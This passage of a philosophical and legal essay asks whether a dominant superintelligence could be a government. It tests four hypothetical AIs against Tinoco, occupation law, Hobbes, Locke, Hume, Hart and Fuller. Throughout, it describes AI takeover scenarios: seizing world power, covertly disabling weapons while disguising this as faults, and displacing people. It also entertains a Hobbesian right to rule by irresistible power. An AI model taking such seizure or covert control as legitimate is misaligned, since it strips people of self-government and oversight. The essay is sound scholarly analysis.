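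Many leading powers had refused to recognise Tinoco, and Costa Rica presented this as the best evidence against him. Twenty states had recognised him, including Germany, Spain and Brazil. The United States had refused because he had seized power illegally, and Taft thought that Britain, France and Italy had probably followed its lead. Taft treated recognition as evidence of control. A refusal is usually good evidence that a regime doesn't control its country if states refuse because they doubt its control, but much weaker evidence if they refuse because they disapprove of how it came to power. In this case, the refusals could not outweigh the evidence in the record that Tinoco controlled the country.

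Taft also rejected the argument that Britain could not rely on the acts of a government it had refused to recognise. He reasoned that Britain would be barred only if its earlier conduct had led Costa Rica into a position where the truth would now harm it, and this had not happened.

Costa Rica also objected that Tinoco had broken the country's 1871 constitution. Taft replied that if this mattered, no revolution against a country's fundamental law could create a new government, which was plainly untrue. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could be a de facto government even if it took power in breach of every constitution on Earth.

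It is less clear whether such a government needs the people's acceptance. Taft relied on the acquiescence of the Costa Rican people, and he quoted a complaint in a later official report that "the country applauded" Tinoco's election. But Costa Rica's lawyers argued that no one could have removed Tinoco by ballot or raised an army against him inside the country. Taft answered that it was not important what had enabled Tinoco to govern effectively and peaceably. This suggests that acquiescence can come from helplessness, in which case the open ruler would have it too.

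Taft accepted Britain's argument about Tinoco's government but ruled against Britain in the case. According to Probe International's *Annual Digest of Public International Law Cases* (1988), he found the bank's transactions "full of irregularities" and held that Costa Rica had committed no international wrong by annulling them. The bank had good reason to know that the money was for Tinoco's personal use as he prepared to leave. The oil concession failed because it lacked the approval that Tinoco's own constitution required. So even a ruler in full control of a country can do things that are not valid acts of its government. An official who spends public money on his retirement is not governing, and most of what the indifferent power does is closer to this than to running a country.

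### Statehood, occupation and emergencies

Taft had to decide who governed a state that plainly existed. The Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American states, lists four criteria for statehood: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A superintelligence could supply the government, but it would still need a population. If the indifferent power cleared its territory of all people, it would have no population and so would not be running a state.

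The fourth criterion, the capacity to deal with other states, is hard to apply to a superintelligence that openly ruled the whole world, because there would be no other states. But lawyers generally treat this capacity as a sign of independence, and a ruler that no one could resist would certainly be independent.

The universal adviser might also leave every country independent in name only, as Manchukuo was. Japan set up this supposedly independent state in north-eastern China in 1932. A League of Nations inquiry found that Japanese officials and advisers held the main political power there, and most countries refused to recognise it. However, the Japanese army stood behind those advisers, whereas a minister who ignores the universal adviser comes to no harm.

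Military occupation is a clear case of control without sovereignty. Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, a territory is occupied when it is actually under the authority of a hostile army, and only as far as that army has established its authority and can exercise it. The occupier must restore public order and, unless absolutely prevented, respect the laws already in force. It may collect existing taxes, but it has to pay for the administration, and it may not make the inhabitants swear allegiance. During the First World War, for example, German officials governed Brussels from day to day, but the country's lawful government was in exile in France and its sovereign was still King Albert. (Hobbes likewise thought that victory alone gave a conqueror no right to rule.)

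To occupy a place, an army must do more than be the strongest force there. In 2005, to decide whether Ugandan troops had occupied part of the Congo, the International Court of Justice asked whether they had replaced the Congolese government's authority with their own. It found that they had in Ituri, where a Ugandan general had created a new province and appointed its governor. In 2024 the Court accepted that an occupier need not always keep troops on the ground. It pointed to Israel's continuing control over Gaza's borders and its collection of import and export taxes there.

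A superintelligence whose machines could reach any town within minutes might not need garrisons either. But in both decisions the judges looked for authority that the occupier actually exercised, as well as the ability to exercise more. An open ruler that had just seized power would meet this condition, and the law of occupation gives a fair list of the duties it would have to the people under it. The analogy weakens with time, because the law treats occupation as temporary and nobody could ever make the open ruler leave.

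Another rule covers people who step in when officials are missing. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, included it as Article 9 of its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Under this rule, the conduct of a person or group counts as an act of the state if three conditions hold. They must in fact be exercising elements of governmental authority, the official authorities must be absent or in default, and the circumstances must call for someone to exercise that authority. After Iran's revolution in 1979, for example, Revolutionary Guards acted as immigration and customs officers at Tehran airport. A tribunal later held Iran responsible when they took an American's money, although the guards were not yet an official body. (A separate article deals with private companies that a state's law empowers to perform public functions.)

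If an earthquake killed a city's officials and a machine began rationing water and directing traffic, a rule like Article 9 could make its acts those of the state. This would not make the machine a government. The Commission's commentary distinguishes such stopgaps from a regime like Tinoco's, which replaces the whole apparatus of the state and so acts as the state in its own right. The hidden guardian fits Article 9 badly, because the officials are still doing their jobs. If their failure to prevent war counted as default, the law would treat a country whose missiles the guardian disabled as having sabotaged itself.

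### Afghanistan since 2021

The Taliban, an Islamist movement, took over Afghanistan in August 2021 as American-led troops withdrew, and has run the country since. Russia recognised its government in July 2025 and was still the only country to have done so in November 2026, according to Naharnet's *Russian delegation visits Afghanistan to discuss trade and investment with the Taliban* (2026).

Other governments still deal with the Taliban. IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026) reports that China, Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates have accepted its ambassadors without formally recognising it. Qatar and Belarus have sent ambassadors who presented their credentials in Kabul. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* attributes the growing contact to trade, security and migration, and the lack of recognition to concerns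 about the rights of women and girls.

These concerns are about how the Taliban rules, so they presuppose that it does. Pressing it to let girls attend secondary school would make little sense if it didn't control the schools. On Taft's reasoning, refusals of this kind are weak evidence against a government's existence, and the Taliban looks like a de facto government even though only one state has recognized it, compared with twenty for Tinoco's government. Recognition still has practical value. In 2021, the United States froze about seven billion dollars of the Afghan central bank's reserves, and lack of recognition has made it harder for the Taliban to claim the money.

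Recognition would be a less useful guide to whether a dominant superintelligence is a government. Governments can refuse to recognise the Taliban because it cannot compel recognition, so their choices are informative. The open ruler could demand recognition from everyone, or take whatever it wanted without being recognised. States could not recognise the hidden guardian, since they would not know that it existed.

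### Whether the ruler has to be human

The wording of some of these texts seems to exclude a machine. Weber wrote of a "human community" and of "men dominating men", and Article 9 refers to a person or group of persons. Others do not specify whether a ruler must be human. The Montevideo Convention requires a government but does not specify who must staff it, and Taft asked only about a regime's control, its rivals and its work.

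Weber's wording probably matters less than it appears to. He treats rulers as human throughout, but he gives no argument that they must be. His theory of legitimacy is mainly about why people obey, and a machine ruler's subjects would still be human. They could be devoted to a machine, as people have been devoted to gods. Weber also listed fear of the vengeance of magical powers among the motives for obedience.

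Legal rules are harder to extend, because lawyers consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Taft's rule lets foreigners deal with whoever runs a country and prevents each new government from lightly cancelling the obligations of the last. A company that bought an oil concession from a machine ruler would need this protection as much as one that bought it from a general. The law of occupation protects inhabitants from a power that owes them no loyalty, and they would need that protection at least as much if the power were a machine. These purposes therefore support applying the rules to non-human rulers, even though their drafters never encountered any.

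The rules seem to assume that a ruler has rough equals. Taft could hear the case because Britain and Costa Rica both agreed to accept his decision, and a government usually has some reason to honour its obligations when other governments can retaliate. A dominant superintelligence could count as a government under these rules, but nobody could make it go to arbitration or comply with an award.

The open ruler is a government on nearly every version of the effective control test, although it may not meet Weber's if no one believes it has a right to rule. The hidden guardian can decide whether there is war, but it claims no monopoly of force and runs no administration. The universal adviser leaves both the claim and the administration to existing states. The indifferent power controls territory most firmly of the four, but it does not govern, because it only removes the people who live there.

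## Governed subjects or conquered creatures

A farmer who fences deer out of his field doesn't govern them, and the deer don't understand what the fence is for. A slave on the same farm knows what the farmer wants and what will happen if he refuses. Several well-known political philosophers held that the farmer doesn't govern the slave either, because mastery and government are different relations. If they are right, a superintelligence could constantly give people orders as their owner without governing them.

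### Masters and rulers

Aristotle argued in *The Politics* that a master, the head of a household, a king and a statesman exercise different kinds of rule, and don't differ only in how many people they rule. A statesman rules free people who are his equals and takes turns with them in office, while a master rules slaves, whom Aristotle classed as living tools. In Book III, Aristotle adds that the two kinds of rule have different purposes. A master rules mainly for his own benefit, and looks after his slave only because his rule would end if the slave died. Political rule, like medicine, is for the good of the people under it. On this account, a tyrant rules a political community as a master rules slaves.

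Aristotle also believed that some people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master, just as he thought tame animals are better off under human rule. One can reject this belief and still keep his distinction between kinds of rule. But a superintelligence would differ from people in ability far more than any Greek master differed from his slaves, and it is unclear whether the distinction would still apply.

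Aristotle came close to considering this when he imagined someone whose virtue and political ability were beyond comparison. Such a person would be like "a God among men" and could not be an ordinary citizen, because laws are for equals. People who tried to legislate for him would be like the hares in a fable who demanded equality from the lions. Greek democracies banished citizens who became too powerful, but Aristotle doubted that this was right for someone outstanding in virtue. He concluded that everyone else should gladly obey such a man as king for life. So for Aristotle, a gap in ability does not turn government into mastery if the superior person rules for the common good. But his god among men is superior in virtue as well as ability, and a superintelligence could be dominant without being virtuous.

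Aristotle also remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. A superintelligence with its own machines would not need human labor, so it would lack even the master's selfish reason for keeping his slaves alive. An indifferent superintelligence would therefore treat people less like slaves than like wild animals on land it wants.

Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government*, distinguished three kinds of power. Parental power is for governing children, for their own good, until they can reason for themselves. People entrust political power to governors to make and enforce laws that protect everyone's lives, liberties and possessions. Despotical power is an absolute power to take someone's life at will. Locke argued that nobody can grant it by agreement, because nobody has such power over his own life. He thought only captives taken in a just war are subject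 to it, because they forfeited their lives by attacking others. He called despotical power "the state of war continued" and considered absolute dominion incompatible with civil society.

On Locke's account, a superintelligence that seized absolute power over peaceful people would have no right to it, because they had attacked no one and it would be the aggressor. It might reply that people are children compared with it, but Locke's parental power ends once children can understand the law they have to live under, and most adults can, however clever their ruler is.

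Locke's argument is more vulnerable in its reliance on human equality. He says nature makes no distinction between one man and another that could justify absolute power, and earlier in the treatise he assumes that people may use "inferior" creatures for their own purposes. He does not say whether a being as far above people as people are above sheep may use them in the same way.

Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762), without relying on equality, that if strength created a right to rule, the right would pass to whoever became stronger, and anyone who could safely disobey would be entitled to do so. Such a right would add nothing to the fact of strength. A traveller facing a robber's pistol has to hand over his purse, but if he could hide it, he would have no duty to give it up, however intelligent the robber was.

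Rousseau added that subduing a multitude is very different from ruling a society. A man who enslaved people one after another, even half the world, would be a master with many slaves, not the ruler of a people. His interest would still be private, and his slaves would have no common good. When he died, his empire would fall apart like an oak burnt to ashes.

A superintelligence need not die, so its empire might never fall apart at its ruler's death, which would show that force alone had held it together. Unlike the scattered individuals whom Rousseau's conqueror enslaves, the people it conquered would already belong to nations with courts, parliaments and common interests. If it kept these nations intact and ruled through their institutions, it would be ruling societies, though Rousseau would still deny that it had any right to. If it broke them up and dealt with each person separately, his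 description of a master and his slaves would fit.

### Submission after a conquest

Hobbes thought that a conqueror gains the right to rule when the defeated promise to obey him, not through victory alone. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, he describes people who make this promise in return for their lives and bodily liberty. They thereby authorise whatever the conqueror does and become his subjects. Hobbes calls the result a commonwealth by acquisition. He thought it differs from a state founded by agreement only in that people submit because they fear the conqueror rather than one another. He denied that fear makes a promise void, because then nobody in any state would be obliged to obey. In his view, both kinds of ruler have the same rights, including the right to make laws, judge disputes and appoint ministers.

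According to Hobbes, a captive in chains has promised nothing, so he may escape and even kill his captor without doing wrong. But a person who has promised obedience, and whom the victor trusts to move about freely, has a duty to obey. The promise can be unspoken if there are clear signs of it. Hobbes would therefore judge whether a superintelligence had subjects by how people behaved after its victory. If they laid down their arms, paid its taxes and took their disputes to its courts, they had probably submitted.

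It is less clear what trust would mean here. A human victor who unchains a prisoner takes a risk, because the prisoner may run away. If a superintelligence watched everyone and could stop any escape before it began, it would risk nothing, and the people walking about might be more like inmates of a very large prison. Hobbes requires both bodily liberty and trust, but he had no reason to consider a ruler who could grant liberty without needing to trust anyone.

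Rousseau rejected the whole bargain. He argued that an agreement that gives one side everything and the other nothing binds nobody, and that a conquered people obeys only as far as it has to, so its war with the conqueror continues. He also argued that parents could not promise away their children's freedom, so each generation would have to accept or reject the ruler again. Locke took a middle position, holding that slavery ends as soon as captor and captive agree on terms. The three men disagree about which agreements count, but each holds that a human conqueror without a valid one is still at war with the conquered.

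A human conqueror also has practical reasons to want an agreement. Rousseau wrote that even the strongest man is never strong enough to remain master forever unless he turns strength into right and obedience into duty. Conquerors sleep, grow old and depend on their guards. A dominant superintelligence would have none of these weaknesses, so it could keep control without anyone's promise to obey.

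Hobbes considered a power of this kind in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan*. He thought everyone naturally has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else, but people give this right up because they are too evenly matched to enforce it. A man of irresistible strength, he wrote, would have had no reason to give it up and could have ruled the others at his own discretion. Hobbes thought only God has such strength, and that God's right to rule comes from that power and not from having created people. A dominant superintelligence would come closer to irresistible power than any human has, so by Hobbes's reasoning it would seem to have a right to rule that a human conqueror could have only if the conquered promised to obey.

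In the same chapter, however, Hobbes sets a limit on who can be a subject. God's power extends to animals, plants and stones, but Hobbes says that calling this a kingdom is only a metaphor. To reign in the proper sense is to govern people by one's word, with rewards for those who obey and threats against those who do not. Animals are not God's subjects because they cannot understand his commands. Atheists are not his subjects either, because they accept no command as coming from him, and Hobbes classes them as enemies. By this definition, the hidden guardian could have a right to rule everyone and still reign over nobody, because it has never told anyone what to do.

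In chapter 20, Hobbes says that a large family is not properly a commonwealth unless it is strong enough that nobody could subdue it without risking a war. When people are too weak to defend themselves even together, each may save himself by fleeing or submitting, as a few soldiers may when an army surprises them. Every country would be in the position of those soldiers against a dominant superintelligence. Its citizens could each surrender without betraying their country, because it could no longer give them the protection for which they obeyed it.

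### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), considered a similar gap in power from the stronger side. He imagined people living among creatures that could reason but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make people feel their resentment. He thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever people wanted. The two groups would not form a society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

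This follows from Hume's view that justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He supports this view by imagining different circumstances and asking whether anyone would still need the rules. If nature supplied everything as freely as air, nobody would bother with property. If everyone cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves, nobody would mark the boundaries between fields. Nobody blames shipwreck survivors for taking whatever will keep them alive, regardless of who owned it. Property rules are useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but sufficient and people are selfish but able to see the advantages of restraint. The example of the weaker creatures is meant to show that the rules also stop being useful when one side can take what it likes without suffering for it.

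But property rules would be extremely useful to the creatures. Hume can ignore this only because he measures usefulness to the public, which does not include them. In his account, their weakness excludes them from society and therefore from justice. The passage gives no separate argument that weakness should exclude them.

If people are the weaker creatures, the passage means that they would keep their houses, savings and land only with the superintelligence's permission. The philosopher Brian Barry noticed in 1989 that a species with advanced technology could put people in this position. According to Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Barry thought Hume would then have to accept that justice would be suspended immediately, even among human beings. This last step seems too quick, because rules between equals can be useful even when someone stronger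 could overturn them. Allied prisoners in German camps during the Second World War, for example, traded their rations at settled prices, using cigarettes as money, although the guards could have confiscated everything.

If humans were the weaker party, they might also lose the gentle treatment that Hume thought the weak could still expect. He regarded humanity as a feeling natural to human beings, and Zagorac argues that it works through sympathy, which passes one person's feelings to another. She thinks it protects the weak poorly even when the strong are human, because people feel for everyone but act mainly for those close to them. A superintelligence might have no such feeling, or it might have a more reliable one if its makers had managed to build it in. We can't predict which from Hume's account of human nature.

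Martha Nussbaum objected that Hume's condition would exclude people with disabilities from justice, along with women and animals. Simon Hope replied that Hume wrote of another "species" because human beings depend on one another too much for such an inequality to arise between them. This may answer Nussbaum about disability, but it does not help people facing a superintelligence, which would be a different kind of being and might not depend on them for anything. Michael Ridge complains that Hume's view would have people manage the creatures' lives for the creatures' own good. According to one defence of Hume, the creatures feel no unease at depending completely on someone stronger. The passage would then not apply to people, who would feel that unease keenly.

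*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) starts from a different basis for justice, John Rawls's political conception of the person. On that conception, anyone who has a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good is a full member of society, with claims that others must take seriously. They don't also need the ability to make others suffer for their wrongs. People would keep both capacities under a dominant superintelligence, so they would keep their claims against it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could have both capacities too, even without feelings. A superintelligence with a sense of justice could treat people fairly even if it had no reason to fear their resentment. But one without a sense of justice might ignore people's claims, and Rawls's conception gives them no way to enforce those claims.

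Hume saw that the strong misjudge who counts as weak. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had "tempted us to imagine ourselves" as masters over animals, and to abandon justice and even humanity. A superintelligence would presumably be better at measuring the gap between itself and people, but it would still decide for itself what followed from that gap.

Hume's view of justice leaves open whether the stronger party governs. Annette Baier pointed out in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume describes the creatures' position in terms that sound social, such as command, obedience and possession, even though he denies that there is any society. In a later passage, Hume imagines "a perfect theocracy", in which an infinitely intelligent being governs by deciding each case separately and could give the most property to the most virtuous. He thought human beings need general rules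 because they would never agree about who deserved what. So Hume was willing to describe a vastly superior mind as governing, and he ruled out justice between unequals more clearly than he ruled out government.

### Human power over animals

People's power over other animals is the only real case of something like dominance across a large gap in ability, and it is less complete than it looks. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were ruining wheat crops, and withdrew them after they had killed perhaps a thousand of some twenty thousand birds. People have cleared rats from hundreds of islands, but rats still live in most large cities despite long campaigns against them. Still, an individual hen or cow cannot effectively resist its owner, and people kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year.

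Dinesh Wadiwel's *The War against Animals* (2015) describes the relationship between humans and animals as war. Wadiwel draws on Michel Foucault's idea that politics can be a war continued by other means, so that orderly institutions may preserve an earlier victory. On this view, a slaughterhouse can be part of a war even if its workers bear the animals no ill will and break no law. He also argues that people took charge of animals by force and only afterwards justified it with a belief in their own superiority.

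Describing domination as war is an old idea. Aristotle called the art of acquiring slaves a kind of "hunting or war", and Locke and Rousseau both thought that war continues between a master and his slaves. But in their accounts the parties can usually end the war by coming to terms. A hen cannot surrender or negotiate, so a war against animals could end only if people chose to stop. People fighting a superintelligence could at least offer terms, although it would have little reason to accept any it disliked.

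Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, in *Zoopolis* (2011), ask what political relationships people ought to have with animals. They hold that every animal that can feel has basic rights, such as the right not to be killed or confined for human purposes, and that its further rights depend on how it lives with people. Dogs, cows and other domesticated animals should be citizens, because people brought them into human society and bred them to depend on it. Wild animals should be sovereign over their own territories, like foreign nations, since they can look after themselves and mainly need protection from invasion. Pigeons, foxes and other animals that live among people without depending on anyone in particular should be denizens, with a secure right to stay but fewer benefits and duties than citizens.

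Citizenship seems the hardest of these to defend, because a cow cannot read a law or vote. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare domesticated animals to people with severe intellectual disabilities, who can be citizens with the help of someone who knows them well and can interpret what they want. They also point out that animals learn and follow rules of social life. Guide dogs, for instance, learn commands, and trainers teach them to refuse an order to step into traffic. But this arrangement gives the interpreter a great deal of power. If a superintelligence told people that it had worked out what they really wanted, they might be no more able to check this than a cow is to correct a farmer.

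Wadiwel mostly describes how people treat animals now, and Donaldson and Kymlicka mostly propose how people should treat them, so one can accept much of both. *Zoopolis* is more useful for imagining people as the weaker party, because it shows that a large gap in ability is compatible with quite different relationships. People might share a society with a superintelligence and depend on it, keep territories that it left alone, or live at the edges of its activities like urban foxes. In the last two relationships, the stronger party mostly leaves the weaker one to run its own life, so a superintelligence could treat people very well without governing them. The indifferent power allows none of the three, because it moves people whenever they are in its way.

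### Being a subject

These writers suggest three things that might make someone a ruler's subject: interests the ruler has to serve, an ability to answer back, or rules addressed to them.

Aristotle and Locke treat the ruler's duty to serve the interests of the ruled as central, but this duty distinguishes good government from bad better than it distinguishes government from other things. Aristotle lists tyranny as a perverted form of government, so on his view a ruler who ignores his subjects' interests still governs them. Having the duty is also not enough to make someone a ruler, since a vet ought to serve a sick horse's interests but doesn't govern it.

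In Hume's passage, answering back means being able to make the stronger party regret what it has done. If subjects needed this ability, a dominant superintelligence could not govern anyone, even if it had laws, courts and taxes. This seems too strict, because a dictator's most helpless prisoner is still subject to the dictator's laws. Answering back might also mean pleading a case before someone who will listen. A ruler who hears appeals is easier to tolerate and has a better claim to obedience, but one who refused every petition would still be ruling.

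Rules addressed to people who can understand them are a better mark of government, and this explains why animals are not subjects of the states that control them. A law about keeping dogs on leads is addressed to their owners, and a ban on cruelty to horses is addressed to their keepers. A court at Falaise in Normandy treated a sow as a subject when it hanged her in 1386 for killing a child, which looks absurd because the sow could not have known there was a law. The guide dog is a partial exception because it responds to commands and can refuse some of them, which suggests that being a subject is a matter of degree.

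Slavery is the hardest case for this view, because masters give slaves orders and punish disobedience. In *The Federalist* No. 54 (1788), James Madison presented the argument of southern states that wanted to count slaves towards their seats in Congress. The law punished slaves for violence against others, he wrote, and so treated them as moral persons and members of society as well as property. That law was monstrously unjust, but it governed the people it punished. A slave can therefore be the subject of a state that has no right to his obedience. Locke and Rousseau give good reasons to think that a master has no right to rule, but these reasons do not show that someone who makes laws for the people he has conquered is not governing them.

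A power that never tells people what they must do has no subjects, however much it affects them. But giving orders is not enough to make a power a government. Rousseau's robber tells the traveller what to do, and nobody would call him a government, so whether a power governs must also depend on what kind of orders it gives.

By this test the open ruler has subjects, even if it is cruel and they never agreed to obey it. The hidden guardian has none because it never speaks to people, and the indifferent power has none because it moves people as it would move animals. The universal adviser speaks to nearly everyone, listens to their replies and may serve their interests well, but people are its clients rather than its subjects as long as it only recommends.

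## Rules, commands and obedience

Suppose Rousseau's robber took over the road, ordered everyone who used it to give him a tenth of their goods, and collected this for thirty years. His order would cover a whole kind of conduct, people would routinely obey it, and the payments would look much like a tax. The English jurist John Austin thought threats become law in roughly this way, provided the person making them takes orders from nobody else. If governing means ruling by law, and Austin was right about law, a superintelligence could govern quite easily, though later legal philosophers thought law required more.

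### Austin's sovereign

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), Austin defines a law as a kind of command. One person commands another by expressing a wish while being able and willing to harm him if he does not comply. Even a courteous request can be a command if it comes from a general with troops at the door. A small chance of a small harm is enough, but the offer of a reward is not, because it persuades people without binding them. A command is a law if it requires or forbids a kind of act. An order to hold back the grain already loaded for export is not a law, even though it binds the whole country, because it concerns one particular set of acts.

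In Austin's account, law in the strict sense comes from a sovereign, a definite person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. A viceroy is not sovereign, even if his whole province obeys him, because he obeys the king. Green (2009) points out in *Legal Positivism* that we can establish these facts about obedience without asking whether the sovereign has a moral right to rule.

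The open ruler fits this model well. Its rules cover kinds of conduct, it punishes people who break them, most people would obey it, and it obeys nobody. If it kept presidents and parliaments in office, they would govern on its behalf.

Austin defines law broadly, as a rule that guides an intelligent being and comes from "an intelligent being having power over him", which leaves room for God and would leave room for a machine. But he defines the sovereign as a "determinate human superior" who does not habitually obey another of the same kind. Read literally, this definition would let a parliament that habitually obeyed a machine count as sovereign, because the machine is not human. Austin presumably wrote "human" to allow for kings who obeyed God, and it is hard to believe that he would have called such a parliament sovereign.

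Austin also distinguished sovereignty from dominance. After the Napoleonic Wars, Saxony could not resist the great powers of the Holy Alliance and gave way whenever they made a demand. Austin still considered the Saxon government sovereign, because the demands were few. A superintelligence that gave humanity one order every ten years would likewise leave the world's states sovereign, although none of them could refuse. Austin admitted that nobody can say exactly how many people must obey, or how often, before there is a habit of obedience. He thought it impossible to name the moment when Parliament became the government of England after its war with Charles I. A superintelligence that gave orders a little more often each year might become sovereign without anyone being able to say when.

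The universal adviser commands nobody in Austin's sense, because a command requires both the ability and the willingness to harm people who disobey. The adviser is able to harm people who ignore its advice, but it isn't willing to. Nervous clients might treat its suggestions as orders, but their mistake about its intentions would not make them its subjects.

### The gunman writ large

The best-known criticism of Austin is *The Concept of Law* (1961) by H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford. In its first chapter, *Persistent Questions*, Hart observes that a criminal statute can look like "the gunman situation writ large", because a legislature threatens millions of people with prison much as a gunman threatens to shoot one victim.

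In chapter 5, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart explains what this comparison leaves out. We would say the gunman's victim was obliged to hand over his money, but not that he had an obligation to. Saying he was obliged mainly describes his beliefs and motives, since he expected to get shot and wanted to avoid it. Having an obligation doesn't depend on what anyone fears. A conscript has an obligation to report for service even if he is sure nobody will catch him.

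Austin and others tried to deal with this by defining an obligation as a likelihood of punishment. Hart replied that this definition would make it a contradiction to say that a conscript who had successfully bribed the police still had an obligation to report for duty, which it plainly is not.

A superintelligence might detect every offence and accept no bribes, so no conscript would escape punishment. Every breach of an obligation would then be punished, and people might stop distinguishing between having an obligation and being likely to be punished. But another of Hart's objections applies even if enforcement is perfect. A judge treats a breach of a rule as a reason to punish the offender, not only as a sign that he will be punished.

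Hart says that people take the internal point of view towards a rule when they use it to guide their own conduct and to criticise other people's. Drivers do this when they treat a red light as a reason to stop and criticise anyone who doesn't. Someone who watched the junction for long enough could predict that cars will stop at a red light, but this observer has only the external point of view. So does a resident who rejects the rules and keeps them only to stay out of trouble. Hart thought that no combination of orders, threats and habits could amount to a rule, because none of them involves using a standard to guide and criticise conduct.

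The difference between habitual obedience and accepting a rule is easiest to see when a ruler dies. In the fourth chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart imagines a king, Rex, whose people have long obeyed his threats without any view about whether they should. Hart allows that Rex's realm has some marks of a society under law and may even be called a state. But when Rex dies and his son gives his first order, nobody is yet in the habit of obeying the son. If the order is already law, it must be because people accept a rule about who succeeds.

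A superintelligence might never die, so it could avoid the problem of succession. But it would probably alter itself, and a new version with different aims might start issuing the orders. On Austin's model, people would have to decide whether this was the same ruler, and if it was not, there would be no law until a new habit of obedience had formed. If they accepted that the commands of whichever version was current counted as law, they would be following a rule of the kind Hart describes. If they merely expected the new version to punish them as the old one had, they would have no such rule and would be in the same position as Rex's subjects.

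Hart concluded that a legal system combines two types of rules. Primary rules tell people what they must or must not do. A small, close community could live by these alone, but it would have no way to settle doubts about what the rules were, change them deliberately or decide whether someone had broken one. Secondary rules remedy these defects. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count as law, for example by providing that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Rules of change determine who can make and repeal laws, and rules of adjudication determine who can judge. The open ruler's code, amendments and courts would seem to supply both types of rules. But a rule of recognition exists only if people use it as a standard, so someone would have to accept the machine's word as the test of what is law.

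### Who would have to accept the machine's law

A legal system can exist even if ordinary citizens don't accept its rules as standards. In chapter 6, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey the valid rules, for any reason at all, and officials must accept the secondary rules as common public standards, criticising their own lapses and one another's. In an extreme case, only the officials would accept the rules. Hart calls such a society "deplorably sheeplike" and remarks that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he sees no reason to deny that it has a legal system. The open ruler's directives could therefore be law even if every citizen thought it had no business ruling.

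Suppose a superintelligence that ruled openly employed human judges, and one of them ignored a statute it had enacted. If the other judges said she had got the law wrong, they would be treating the machine's enactments as a standard for all of them. If they only warned her that the machine would find out, each might be obeying just for himself, as a frightened citizen does. Hart argues that a single legal system cannot exist unless its judges treat its rule of recognition as a shared standard.

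The judges would not have to approve of the machine. Hart explains in chapter 9, *Laws and Morals*, that people may accept a legal system out of long-term self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do, even if they decide that morally they ought not to. A judge who took the job for the pension would still count as accepting the system if she applied its law as a standard for everyone. She would be hard to tell apart from a judge who was only afraid. Under a human ruler, we could watch how she behaved when the ruler wasn't checking, but a superintelligence might always be checking.

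The open ruler might instead do without human officials. Hart's account leaves room for machine officials, because he denies that feeling bound is necessary or sufficient for accepting a rule. He requires a critical, reflective attitude, expressed in criticism, demands that others conform, and admissions that such criticism is fair. If a machine court struck down one of the ruler's orders because the ruler had skipped a step in the published procedure, that could be good evidence of this attitude, especially if machine police then stopped enforcing the order. If many separate machines held the offices and corrected one another in this way, both of Hart's conditions could be met even though no human took the internal point of view.

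The case is less clear if a single superintelligence runs every court and office itself. Hart criticised theorists who pictured the whole official world as one person giving orders through various mouthpieces. He thought this picture was either shorthand or "a disastrously confusing piece of mythology", but here it would be literally true. Officials can share a standard only if there are several of them. One mind checking its decisions against its own code is more like a man keeping a New Year's resolution, who can release himself from it whenever he likes. The superintelligence's rule seems closer to that of Rex, who had a state and obedient subjects, than to a modern legal system.

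Hart also thought that some people have to accept a system freely before it can coerce the rest, since no human being is strong enough to subdue everyone else for long without help. He expected that if a few people were vastly stronger, the weak would submit on the best terms they could get and live under the "protection" of rival strongmen. A dominant superintelligence would need no helpers and have no rivals. But Hart regarded the rough equality of human beings as a fact that could have been otherwise, and he did not make it one of his two conditions, so a machine's rules could be law without it.

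### Fuller's eight requirements

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart's conditions were too easy to meet. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes another king called Rex, who sincerely wants to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Among his failures, Rex decides cases one by one without any rules, writes a code but keeps it secret, and later issues rules that nobody can understand or obey. Fuller drew from these failures eight requirements for rules. A ruler can fall somewhat short on several of them and still have law, though poor law, but a complete failure on any one means there is no legal system.

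| Requirement | Open ruler | Hidden guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Rules are general | Passes if its code covers kinds of conduct, but it could write separate rules for every person | Fails: it has a general policy but sets no rules for people |
| People can find out the rules | Passes, since it publishes them | Fails: nobody knows of its ban on wars and rival machines |
| Rules do not apply to past conduct | Passes if it punishes only under rules it has already published | Does not arise, since it judges and punishes nobody |
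| Rules are clear | Can pass, and could explain the code to anyone who asked | Fails: there is nothing to read or understand |
| Rules do not contradict one another | Can pass, since it could check the whole code | Does not arise among its own rules, though it stops soldiers from carrying out lawful orders |
| Rules do not demand the impossible | Can pass if it allows for human limits | Does not arise, since it demands nothing |
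| Rules stay fairly constant | At risk, since it could improve its code every hour | Fails: its policy may never change, but nobody can plan by it |
| Officials act as the rules say | Passes only as long as it chooses to | Fails: it declares no rules and disguises its actions as faults |

The guardian's secrecy would be enough to disqualify it, and most of its other failures follow from that secrecy. Even if it announced its policy, it would still prevent wars physically, without relying on anyone to comply. Fuller described law as an attempt to subject human conduct to the governance of rules. If the guardian makes a missile unable to launch, no one has a choice about launching it that a rule could guide.

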